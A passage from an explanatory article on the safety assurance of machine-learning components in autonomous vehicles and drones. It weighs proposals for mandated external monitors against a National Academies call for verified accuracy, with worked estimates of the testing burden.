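TR 5469 gives information but contains no requirements that a company could comply with. Its designated successor, the three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements but was still being drafted at the start of 2026.

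### Whether governments should require monitors

Bloomfield and Rushby want policymakers to "incentivize or require" external monitoring, diversity, partitioning (keeping a fault in one part from spreading to others) and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses. They also want regulators to examine the deployed system and its setting, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Once engineers know a system's purpose, they can list the ways it could hurt people and work out how dependable each part has to be, which they cannot learn from testing the model alone.

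Their other reason is that a single failure shouldn't be able to cause an accident. A network has a huge number of individually rare defects, so further training will remove some and leave others. An external check can work whichever defects remain, provided that it fails in different circumstances from the network.

This would require more hardware and engineering time from developers, and would reduce performance. A car might need a second set of sensors, separately developed software for them, and an assurance case for the combination. A backup that braked needlessly once in 10,000 miles would cause about 400 sudden stops a week in a fleet the size of Waymo's, some of them in front of other traffic. Where the check itself needs AI, Bloomfield and Rushby want it to be diverse from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating that reliability could take nearly as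 much testing as the monitor was supposed to save.

A legal mandate would also have to define "external". A company could add a distance check that relies entirely on the main system's perception and claim to have complied, but that check would have done little in the Tempe crash. A stricter definition, requiring a monitor with no learned parts, would be easy for the drone to meet but might keep robotaxis off the road.

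The National Academies committee begins with the learned component's own errors. Ordinary training reduces the average error, so a network can do badly in rare situations if it does well in common ones. If pedestrians in fog make up 0.5% of the training examples, a detector that misses all of them can still be right on 99.5% of the examples. The committee concludes that learned components must be redesigned to keep "verified levels of accuracy" throughout their operational domain.

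It still calls for monitoring, with a detector for unfamiliar inputs on every learned component. But such detectors also make mistakes, and the National Academies caution that added safeguards may not fully deal with a model whose performance has declined or that doesn't recognise an unusual situation. Better components would also leave the monitor fewer errors to catch, although Terrosi and colleagues showed that the remaining errors may be harder to detect.

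The committee proposes a research agenda covering new learning methods, ways to specify what data a component needs, and verification that works on much larger networks. This puts no immediate duty on companies. If regulators later made verified accuracy a condition of approval, most of the added work would involve data. Engineers would divide the domain into scenarios and set an error limit for each, according to how much harm a mistake could do. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test data.

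Suppose a company divides its domain into 200 scenarios and has to show, with 95% confidence, that the car misses a hazard less than once in 10,000 demands in each. It would need about 30,000 representative demands per scenario without a miss, or 6 million in total, compared with 30,000 if the limit applied only to the domain as a whole. For a scenario that comes up once in 100,000 miles, collecting 30,000 demands on the road would take 3 billion miles, or about 14 years for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. The company would have to use simulation or staged tests for the rare scenarios, and then show that the simulation or tests resemble real driving.

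The committee expects cars in open traffic to keep meeting things they have never seen, so companies will have to collect new data and retrain. They would then have to verify each new version's accuracy again, at least in the scenarios that the retraining could have affected. With a conventional monitor that makes no assumptions about the network, companies would avoid most of this repeated work, which is a strong practical argument for requiring one wherever engineers can build it. Engineers mostly can't yet build one for a car's perception, so the committee's research would still be needed there even if regulators required monitors.
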